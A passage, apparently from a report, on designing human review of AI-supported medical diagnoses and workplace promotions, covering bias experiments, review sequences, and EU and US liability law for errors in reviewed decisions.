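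A primary care doctor with at least five years' experience reviewed the case on a single screen, which showed the full transcript beside the note and the draft message. The doctor could edit the note and the draft, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Nothing reached the patient until the doctor had made that decision. The team designed the screen with ten practising doctors, who wanted easy access to the original conversation. That access matters because a summary can be entirely wrong, as the false diabetes diagnosis in London showed.

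The trial used 60 scenarios played by actors. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Independent physicians judged that AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the decisions after review were better too. Reviewing AMIE's work took less time than full consultations had in earlier research.

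The clinicians were at a disadvantage, because doctors don't normally interview patients without giving any advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who may be more used to such limits, did better than the doctors on many measures. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study also doesn't show how the arrangement would work with real patients, who may be vague, frightened or in a hurry.

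The reviewing doctor reads the transcript but doesn't see the patient. If AMIE never asks about a recent flight, the transcript won't mention one, and the doctor may not think of a blood clot. The option to call the patient is therefore essential to the design, and a clinic should worry if its doctors almost never use it.

### Reducing review in stages

Utah has gone further than Google's trial. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded some riskier groups, such as opioid painkillers. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the AI could then renew drugs in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

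Moving one drug class at a time is sensible, because a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may handle antidepressants badly. But 250 cases can't rule out a rare error. If the doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A system that makes one dangerous error per 200 renewals on average would make none in 250 about 29 per cent of the time.

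Prescription renewals suit this approach better than new diagnoses because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. A clinic that adopts the approach should keep checking a random sample after the first stage and restore full review if it finds a serious error. It should also restart the count whenever the company changes the model.

### A sequence for a clinic

The steps below are for a screening clinic that doesn't have enough staff for two people to read every mammogram. A clinic with enough staff should keep both readers for every mammogram and also send any that the AI flags to arbitration.

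1. Before anyone reads the images, staff match them to the patient, request any earlier ones and confirm that the AI has received the file. If the AI can't process a case, two people read it.
2. The first reader sees the current and earlier images and any symptoms that the woman has reported, and records a decision and a location. Only then does the AI's result appear. (MASAI's readers saw the risk score first and did well, so this is a precaution.)
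3. The two results determine what happens next, as in the table below.
4. Two people who haven't yet read the case arbitrate. They look at the images first, then at the earlier opinions and the AI's marks. If they dismiss a mark, they write down why, even if only "unchanged since 2023".
5. The system records each person's decision, the location, the time taken, what was on the screen and the version of the AI. It later adds the outcome, including any interval cancer.

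| First reader | AI | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Clears | Clears | A second, blinded reader if earlier images are missing or the woman has symptoms, and for a random sample of the others. Otherwise clear her. |
| Clears | Flags | Arbitration |
| Flags | Clears | A second, blinded reader. Recall her if both agree, otherwise go to arbitration. |
| Flags | Flags | Recall |

The clinic should also track the share of women the AI flags each week. In GEMINI the AI flagged 14.6 per cent, compared with 13.0 per cent in earlier data from the same site, and the researchers suspected that a software update to the X-ray machines might have caused the increase. A change of that size would send many more cases to arbitration before anyone noticed a mistake.

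A doctor reviewing a language model's diagnosis should read the record or transcript and write down the most likely diagnosis before opening the model's answer. If the two diagnoses agree, the doctor still checks the facts the treatment depends on, such as allergies, doses and test results. If they differ in a way that would change the treatment, a second doctor reviews the case or the first doctor calls the patient. The clinic keeps the model's original text and the doctor's edits so it can later see who changed what.

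Some patients can't wait for a full review. One of AMIE's notes in the Google study failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care, and such a patient could get worse while the note waits for review. The clinic should therefore list in advance the findings that one qualified person should act on immediately, such as suspected bleeding in the brain, a possible heart attack or signs of sepsis. That person arranges the transfer or emergency test while the second review takes place. The clinic can use an AI's flag to prioritize a case, but it should never use a reassuring result to lower the priority of a patient with worrying symptoms.

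Acting early makes most sense for steps that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong, such as a scan or a night under observation. Surgery or chemotherapy should wait for the second opinion unless the delay itself endangers the patient. With a mammogram, a few days rarely matter, so Ruth's readers can wait for her old images. The clinic should still set a limit, perhaps a week, after which two readers go ahead without the old images.

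## Reviewing an AI-supported promotion

No later test shows who deserved a promotion, so Imran's employer can only check whether a candidate met criteria that it wrote down beforehand. A wrong rejection then means turning down someone who met them. This is a narrower mistake than overlooking the best leader, but a reviewer can find it.

Managers' ratings are a poor way to test an AI system used for promotions. Suppose managers have long given women lower ratings than men for the same work. A system that learns from those ratings will rank women lower. If the employer checks the system's predictions against next year's ratings, the predictions will look accurate because the same managers will have given those ratings too.

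Promotion reviewers also tend to know the candidate. Imran's manager has worked with him for years, whereas a radiologist has usually never met Ruth. That gives the manager a basis for disagreeing with the AI, but the manager may also like Imran or resent the months he spent on leave. And unlike a radiologist, who gains nothing by missing Ruth's cancer, the manager can gain by holding Imran back, because that keeps a fast claims handler in his current job.

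### What the AI does and what managers decide

IBM's consulting business decides on promotions every quarter, and the process used to take up to ten weeks out of twelve, according to Spencer's *Creating the future of human resources* (IBM, 2022). One human resources (HR) partner gathered data on 15,000 to 17,000 employees into spreadsheets with about 75 columns, and managers searched hundreds or thousands of cells to see who qualified. A software assistant called HiRo now collects the data and shows each manager which employees meet the promotion criteria and what the others still lack. The manager, the HR partner and a practice lead decide on any nomination or pay rise. In the pilot region, the process now takes about five weeks.

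Williams (2023), in *IBM’s HR team saved 12,000 hours in 18 months*, described how IBM's AI uses past ratings, skills, training and length of service to make recommendations, which managers then cross-check. A manager can ask why someone isn't on the list and may learn, for example, that the employee lacks a certificate and when the next exams are. Such a reason is good because anyone can check it, but the manager first has to notice that a name is missing.

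IBM's head of HR has said that an AI agent sends 30,000 managers a report of who is eligible for promotion in their teams, and that HR partners then make sure "we've promoted the right people" (CEOInterviews, *Nickle Lamoreaux on promotions*, undated). Several people take part, but they seem to start from the same report. If it omitted an employee's certificate, they would all be misled unless one of them checked the source.

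IBM's published results are mostly about time saved, and they are inconsistent. Spencer reports a saving of 12,000 hours in one quarter but elsewhere gives the same figure for a year, while Williams reports nearly the same figure for the whole HR department over 18 months. Neither reports how many recommendations managers overrode or how many qualified people the system left out.

Employers can also buy such a tool from the software company Oracle, whose Promotion Assistant runs on large language models. According to Oracle's *AI Agent Enhancements for Promotion Processes*, it can assess the eligibility of everyone who reports to a manager and produce a single report. It can also write the notes that accompany a promotion, combining its own reasoning with colleagues' feedback and performance data. The employer's usual approval process still applies. Oracle's *Promote Workers with AI Assistance*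 describes the related Promotion Advisor's assessment as advisory. A manager may promote someone who doesn't fully meet the criteria and record why.

The automatic notes are the riskiest feature, because whoever approves the promotion may take them for the manager's own view. The approver would then be reading the AI's assessment twice. Managers should write their own reasons, even if the result is shorter and clumsier than the automatic notes. They should also have to explain why they passed over anyone the AI found eligible.

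### How reviewers respond to biased advice

Two large experiments suggest that a manager who merely approves an AI's list won't reliably remove its bias. One studied the selection of strangers for jobs and the other for jobs or loans, so neither tested promotion.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the larger experiment, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to repay. Then 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made twelve choices between two of these people, as if hiring or lending. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done many sums or repaid a lot.

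About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair system didn't reduce bias by nationality.

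The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but neither had much influence. Even when the AI gave one person a clearly better overall grade, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. It is worrying that such weak influence still reversed the gender gap. The professionals also had a financial reason to accept biased advice, since most would have earned more by always following either system. An employer that pays managers for their team's results may create a similar incentive.

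In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations need to monitor outcomes continuously and show decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

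People followed biased advice much more closely in the second experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applications in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had to choose more people from one pair than the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were the majority.

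For well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49 per cent of the time without AI advice. This rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a more realistic level of bias, favouring white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time. Even participants who called the advice poor shifted towards it in some conditions. An employer therefore shouldn't accept a manager's assurance that they ignored the AI's ranking.

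Several features of the experiment made it easy to follow the AI. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and nobody lost anything by choosing badly. The researchers excluded the original trials in which participants picked the unsuitable candidate, about 15 per cent of the total. Most importantly, the suitable candidates were equally good, so participants could use the AI's advice to break the tie. The Commission's professionals, by contrast, had money at stake and chose between people who visibly differed in education, income and interview score.

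For promotion, this suggests that a biased ranking does the most harm near the cut-off, where candidates are hard to separate. A manager who knows the candidates has more information to check the AI's advice against than a reviewer who has only their CVs. But personal preferences would still matter, since in the Commission's experiment they influenced choices about as much with AI as without it.

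No comparable experiment on promotion seems to have been published. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the second experiment, told the University of Washington (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get because they are sensitive. Promotion data are probably no easier to get. If managers make their own judgments before they see the AI's ranking, their employer can at least count how often they change their minds afterwards.

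### From written criteria to an appeal

The sequence below is for an employer that uses AI to rank or shortlist its staff.

1. Before anyone runs the AI, the employer writes the criteria. They set out what evidence counts, over what period, and how to treat leave, part-time work and a change of team. They should describe the new job, since closing claims quickly is weak evidence that someone can lead. Two managers then try the criteria on a few old files. If they often disagree, the wording needs more work.
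2. Each employee sees the figures that the AI will use and has a week to correct them. HR corrects the source data and only then runs the ranking. If it has already run the ranking, it runs it again, because one correction can change several people's places.
3. The manager rates each employee against each criterion, gives an example for each rating, and saves the result. Only then does the AI's ranking appear. A manager who changes a rating writes down what prompted the change.
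4. A second reviewer, from outside the reporting line, rates the employee separately. This person sees the criteria, the corrected record and the manager's examples, but neither the manager's ratings nor the AI's ranking.
5. If the two reviewers disagree, or if they agree with each other but not with the AI, the case goes to a panel. The panel reads the evidence first and the ranking last. When the number of posts is fixed, it compares the people around the cut-off with one another.
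6. Everyone whom the employer turns down learns which criterion they didn't meet, what evidence the decision rests on, and what part the AI played. "You ranked fifteenth" is not a reason.
7. Anyone can appeal to a person who has had no part in the case and can change the result. The employer doesn't fill the last posts until the appeals are over.

Suppose Imran closed 640 claims in the eight months he worked, or 80 a month. The system divides by twelve and records 53, which he can correct at the second step. If he is too busy to look, his manager may notice that 53 seems low for him. The second reviewer probably won't, because 53 is believable to someone who doesn't know his work. Imran has another chance to correct the figure on appeal, but only if the letter includes it.

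A second reviewer who has never met Imran can judge only what is in the file, so employees whose managers write vivid examples will do better than those whose managers write "solid performer". When the examples are thin, the reviewer should be able to phone the employee or a colleague the employee names. An HR partner can be a good second reviewer as long as the partner's bonus and appraisal don't depend on the employee's manager.

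The manager knows more but also has more reason to be partial, so the panel should not automatically give the manager's view extra weight when the two disagree. It can ask which of them is relying on something specific. "He ran the team for a month in March and nobody left" should count for more than "I don't see him as a leader".

### A legal right to review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 already requires something like the last two steps for people who work in the EU through digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Most of its rules on automated management protect self-employed people as well as employees, and they apply wherever the platform has its headquarters. The directive doesn't cover Imran, because an insurance company that ranks its own staff is not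 a digital labour platform.

The directive covers systems that take or support decisions such as setting pay, giving access to work, granting promotion "or its equivalent", and closing an account. Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any such decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

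The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with specific reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, possibly by changing the system.

Article 10 covers oversight of the whole system. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The evaluators need the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for using it. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act, if necessary by withdrawing the system. A human must make any decision to suspend or close someone's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm.

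The directive's protection for overseers is worth copying in any company, because a reviewer who fears for her job will rarely override the AI. The review is weaker than the appeal described above, since the directive doesn't require a reviewer who is new to the case. The two-week deadline is long for a courier who can't earn in the meantime, but reasonable for a promotion if the employer keeps the post open.

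### Where to spend the review hours

A sequence designed for forty applicants needs adjusting for a large workforce. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 employees, recommends 100 for promotion and rejects the other 900. Twenty of those rejected meet the written criteria, but the employer doesn't know which ones.

Checking the recommended list can't recover any of the 20, because none of them is on it. It may reveal some people who don't meet the criteria, and it takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. Many employers would check this list because the people on it are about to get a pay rise.

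Reviewing all 900 rejections takes 225 hours. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors finds eight wrongly rejected people, which works out to about 28 hours of review for each. An equally good second reviewer who works independently finds 40 per cent of the remaining 12, or about five more people, at about 47 hours each. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier implies that the second reviewer finds only two or three more, at about 94 hours each.

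The reviewer will also put forward some people who don't qualify. If these are 5 per cent of the other 880, they add 44 names to the eight correct ones. A panel of three that spends half an hour on each of the 52 uses another 78 hours of staff time. The total is still less than a working week for each qualified person recovered, who may otherwise lose thousands in pay every year.

An employer that can't afford this can look first where errors are most likely. Suppose ten of the 20 are among the 150 people just below the cut-off, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 750. (This split is a guess, and a real employer would have to measure it.) One reviewer with the same 40 per cent catch rate would then get these results:

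| Whom the reviewer checks | Hours | Wrongly rejected people found, of 20 | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 recommended | 25 | 0 | None found |
| All 900 rejected | 225 | 8 | 28 |
| The 150 just below the cut-off | 37.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Those 150 and a random 75 of the rest | 56 | 4.4 | 13 |

Checking near the cut-off is by far the most efficient way to recover people. The random sample adds almost nobody, since it contains on average only one of the ten remaining errors. Its purpose is to warn the employer if the ranking is much worse than expected. If 100 of those 750 people met the criteria instead of ten, the reviewer would expect to find four of them in the sample, and the chance of finding none would be less than 2 per cent. With only ten such people, the reviewer finds nobody about two times in three, so an empty result doesn't mean the ranking is sound.

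Neither method is well suited to catching errors like Imran's. If the system ignores a third of an employee's work, that employee may fall hundreds of places, far below the 150 whom the reviewer checks. HR should list everyone who took long leave, worked part time, changed teams or has gaps in their record, and have the reviewer check them wherever they rank. If 80 of the 900 are on this list, checking them takes 20 hours.

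The full review is also less daunting when many managers share it. If 50 managers assess their own staff, the 225 hours come to four and a half hours per manager. They already know the people and should be appraising them anyway. The employer can then save money by having a second reviewer check only the people near the cut-off, those with unusual records, a random sample, and anyone on whom the manager and the AI disagree. If the managers have already found four of the ten near the cut-off, and the second reviewer's errors are independent of theirs, the second reviewer should find two or three of the other six, at about 16 hours for each one found.

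If the number of posts is fixed at 100, the employer has to review the recommended list as well, with the same criteria and care. Otherwise the employer will again rely on the AI's scores to choose whom to drop.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

Suppose an employer promotes 30 of the 200 people it considers from one group (15 per cent) and 8 of the 100 it considers from another (8 per cent). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.53.

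A long-standing American guideline treats a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method may disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it to. The ratio here, 0.53, is well below that, but the numbers are small. If both groups had the same chance of promotion, a gap at least this large would arise about 9 per cent of the time. Moving three promotions from the first group to the second would raise the ratio to 0.81. The employer should treat the result as a reason to investigate, and should combine several years' results where it can.

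It should also calculate the ratio at each stage, because the AI may not have caused the gap:

| Stage | First group, of 200 | Second group, of 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends | 26 (13%) | 12 (12%) | 0.92 |
| The employer promotes | 30 (15%) | 8 (8%) | 0.53 |

In this invented case the reviewers introduced most of the gap, so replacing the software would do little to close it. The employer should read the overrides. It might find that managers promoted people they knew well, or that the panel accepted vague reasons from only some managers.

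The four-fifths guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US government bodies adopted in 1978 to cover both hiring and promotion. Its official standing is now weak. On 9 June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The department argued that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own regulations.

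The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive guidelines, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. But withdrawal would not change Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. Employees and state agencies could still sue over a practice that disadvantages a group, and the employer would still have to show that the practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity.

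The Justice Department wants to make such claims harder to win. In its view, an employer only has to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the claimant must prove that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. Courts don't have to accept that reading, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to take it as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools. An employer should therefore keep calculating the ratio and keep its supporting records, whatever happens to the guideline. The four-fifths threshold was always a rule of thumb, and it can prompt an investigation just as well without official backing.

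A low ratio doesn't entitle the employer to raise some people's scores because of their group. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the department had no strong evidence that it would have been liable for using the results. An employer can safely look for a fault in the method, such as counting months of leave as months of work, then correct it for everyone and rerun the ranking.

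## Who answers when a reviewed decision is wrong

An AI system and one or two readers clear Ruth's mammogram before anyone discovers her cancer. The company that made the AI, the hospital and the readers can each say that one of the others should have caught it. Asking who is responsible mixes up four questions: who had to do the check, who could change the result, who owes Ruth an explanation, and who pays for the harm. Each question can have a different answer. For example, a radiologist reads the image, but the hospital that employs her normally writes to the patient and pays the compensation.

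### Dividing up the responsibility

The table covers a review with two reviewers and an arbitrator. Its entries follow European law where the law specifies who answers for a wrong decision, and are suggestions elsewhere.

| | Check to do | Power over the result | Explanation owed | Payment for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Test the system before release and after each update | Can change the software but not a single case | Known limits and faults, to the operator | For injuries that a defect causes |
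| Operator | Check the data, monitor results, audit finished cases | Sets workload and staffing, and can suspend the system | What happened and why, to the person affected | For its own failings and usually for its employees' negligence |
| First reviewer | Judge the case | Can clear or flag it, subject to later layers | Reasons, in the file | Rarely in person if employed |
| Second reviewer | Judge the case again, independently | Can force arbitration by disagreeing | Reasons, in the file | Rarely in person if employed |
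| Arbitrator | Weigh both opinions and the evidence | Decides disputed cases | Why one opinion prevailed, in the file | Rarely in person if employed |

An operator can use the table to find badly designed jobs. The team that read Mr Ayyub's reply to Uber Eats had a check to do but could not consider his reasons, so it would be unfair to hold its members responsible for the outcome. Reviewers who never pay compensation can still lose a great deal. For example, a radiologist who misses obvious cancers may lose her job or her licence.

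The explanation should come from the operator, because Ruth and Imran deal with the hospital and the employer and may never have heard of the provider. In England, a legal duty of candour requires hospitals to tell patients when an incident in their care has caused significant harm, and to apologise. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will give people in Imran's position a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision. Ruth won't have this right, because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and her mammogram software falls under the medical device rules.

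### What the AI Act asks of the provider and the operator

The AI Act splits human oversight between the provider and the operator. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible and to identify, before selling the system, any oversight measures it expects the operator to take.

The operator must supply reviewers who have, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A reviewer who can't recall a patient lacks authority, and one with no access to earlier images lacks support. The Act doesn't define support or set a minimum time per case, and it leaves operators free to organise their own staff. An operator could therefore formally comply with reviewers who are too busy to notice errors.

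Article 26 also requires the operator to follow the provider's instructions and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. Imran's employer controls his leave records, so the employer, rather than the provider, is responsible for the missing four months, unless the software was designed to do the faulty division. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. Before employers start using such a system, they must also tell workers and their representatives.

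The operator must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is much too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not appear for two or three years. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted the record of what the AI showed the clinician who read the scan. Hospitals should keep these logs at least until the patient's next screening result, and preferably for as long as she could sue.

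These duties start on the same postponed dates as Article 14. Breaking them can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't itself entitle Ruth to compensation, so she needs liability law to claim it.

### When the AI is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It settles that software is a product and that an AI provider counts as its manufacturer. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the provider was careless.

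Many EU countries were behind in June on writing the directive into national law, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Providers update AI systems often, so many hospitals will probably have to work out which directive covers the version they were using on a particular day.

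A missed cancer doesn't by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and nobody can expect software to find every cancer when trained readers don't. Ruth would have a stronger claim if the system performed worse than its provider had stated, or failed on a whole type of image. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, has failed to do so. They have yet to decide whether cancer-detection software counts as such a product.

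The directive makes it easier for people outside the company to prove a defect. If Ruth's claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider doesn't comply. It must also presume one if she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent her kind of injury. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

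The provider can't rely much on the human reviewer as a defence. Its liability to Ruth stays the same if a reader's mistake also contributed to her injury, although national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. A warning in the manual doesn't make a defective product safe. Courts should treat lapses of concentration as part of foreseeable use, and automation bias is so well known that a provider would struggle to call it unforeseeable. A contract can't limit what Ruth can claim either. Anthropic's rule that the qualified person remains responsible for a high-risk recommendation binds its customers but could not remove a patient's rights under the directive.

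A hospital can also become a manufacturer itself, by developing an AI system for its own use or by substantially modifying someone else's.

The directive does nothing for Imran. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and excludes discrimination and purely financial losses.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for people harmed by someone's fault in supplying or using AI. It would have allowed courts, in some cases, to presume that a proven fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims against a careless hospital or employer therefore still depend mainly on national law.

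Britain has kept its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes software delivered online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

### When a doctor or hospital is negligent

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that someone who owed her a duty of care fell below the required standard and so caused her harm. Courts in Britain and the US start from this ordinary test when a doctor has used AI.

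In England, the *Bolam* case of 1957 established that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) applied these rules to screeners who had reported several women's cervical smears as negative. The women later developed cancer. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence, accepting that a screener shouldn't call a smear negative without "absolute confidence". A court may be more forgiving of a reader who misses a faint distortion on a mammogram, because competent readers often disagree about those.

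NHS hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence, and a national scheme pays the claims. A hospital can also be directly liable for running an unsafe system, which matters when the reviewing clinician did her best but working conditions made a proper review impossible.

Proving that a mistake caused harm can be harder than proving the mistake. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a GP wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving for ten years fell from 42 to 25 per cent. He lost his case because that chance was already below 50 per cent before the mistake. Many American states do let patients claim compensation for a lost chance.

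American malpractice law varies by state, and juries decide many of the cases that reach trial after hearing expert witnesses. The standard of care has traditionally been what competent doctors customarily do. Doctors therefore take a legal risk if they follow an AI's unusual advice now, and working without AI could become risky if using it becomes customary. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, moved towards a test of reasonable care that gives custom less weight.

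Many American radiologists are independent contractors, so a patient may have to sue the radiologist rather than the hospital. American makers of medical products can often defend themselves by showing that they adequately warned the doctor. That defence would be much weaker under the new EU directive.

### Can a supplier of hiring tools be liable?

Imran would normally bring a discrimination claim against his employer. An American hiring case is testing whether applicants can also sue the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He says one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

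Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could count as an agent if its customers had delegated to it their usual task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Workday said that its tool only applied the employers' own criteria. Seyfarth explains that the judge found Mobley had plausibly alleged that the tool did more, because he claimed that it recommended some candidates and rejected others. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. When deciding whether to dismiss claims, a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true, so nobody has yet established that the software discriminated.

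In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to bring an age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she said they could use common evidence to show whether the system disadvantaged older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. On that view, a supplier can't defeat a group claim just by pointing out that some customers had attentive recruiters.

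A ruling of 22 June 2026 went further under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were also liable. The judge also let one applicant argue that hiring tools can treat medical leave as a sign of illness and screen people out because of it. Similarly, Imran's leave lowered his score, though nobody intended it to.

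More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to split it up and to refuse to certify wider classes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it "made none of the decisions", that recruiters at each employer made them, and that a court could judge its role only job by job. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

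If Workday wins its job-by-job argument, a recruiter at the end of the process will make it harder for applicants to sue a supplier as a group, even if that recruiter approves everything. The case is about hiring, but the same federal laws cover promotion, so a supplier that ranks existing staff could face the same claim.

The employer stays liable in any case. Judge Lin noted in a 2024 order that employers can't escape discrimination law by delegating hiring to someone else. Similarly, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

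### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because so few lawsuits over AI-assisted diagnosis have reached a verdict, researchers have asked the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

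When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit. Lawyers had expected doctors to be safest giving standard care, whatever the AI recommended. These results suggest that following unusual advice is less risky for doctors than lawyers had expected.

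In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, others that the AI had missed the problem too, and others that it had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. Two other groups also learned how often the AI was wrong when it gave that kind of answer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

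| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared 17 percentage points worse in the brain case and 14 points worse in the cancer case after overruling a correct AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, because the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Disclosing the error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain case, but its effect in the cancer case could also have been due to chance.

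Real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims end without a trial. The participants also knew that the patient had been ill, which makes any missed diagnosis look more careless than it did at the time. But radiologists and their insurers can read these results and see how to limit their legal risk. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's flag risks a lawsuit if the patient turns out to be ill, whereas one who orders a needless scan rarely gets sued.

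If fear of lawsuits makes reviewers follow the AI's flags, much of the benefit of human review could be lost. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration panels rightly overruled the AI on 2,307 healthy women. If the panels had followed all those flags, recalls would have risen from 3.9 per cent of women to about 9 per cent. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by keeping readers' written reasons for dismissing a flag and recording how often the AI's flags prove wrong in their patients. A radiologist's lawyer could then show a jury that the radiologist had been right to dismiss dozens of similar flags.

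### The professional, the organisation or whoever had control

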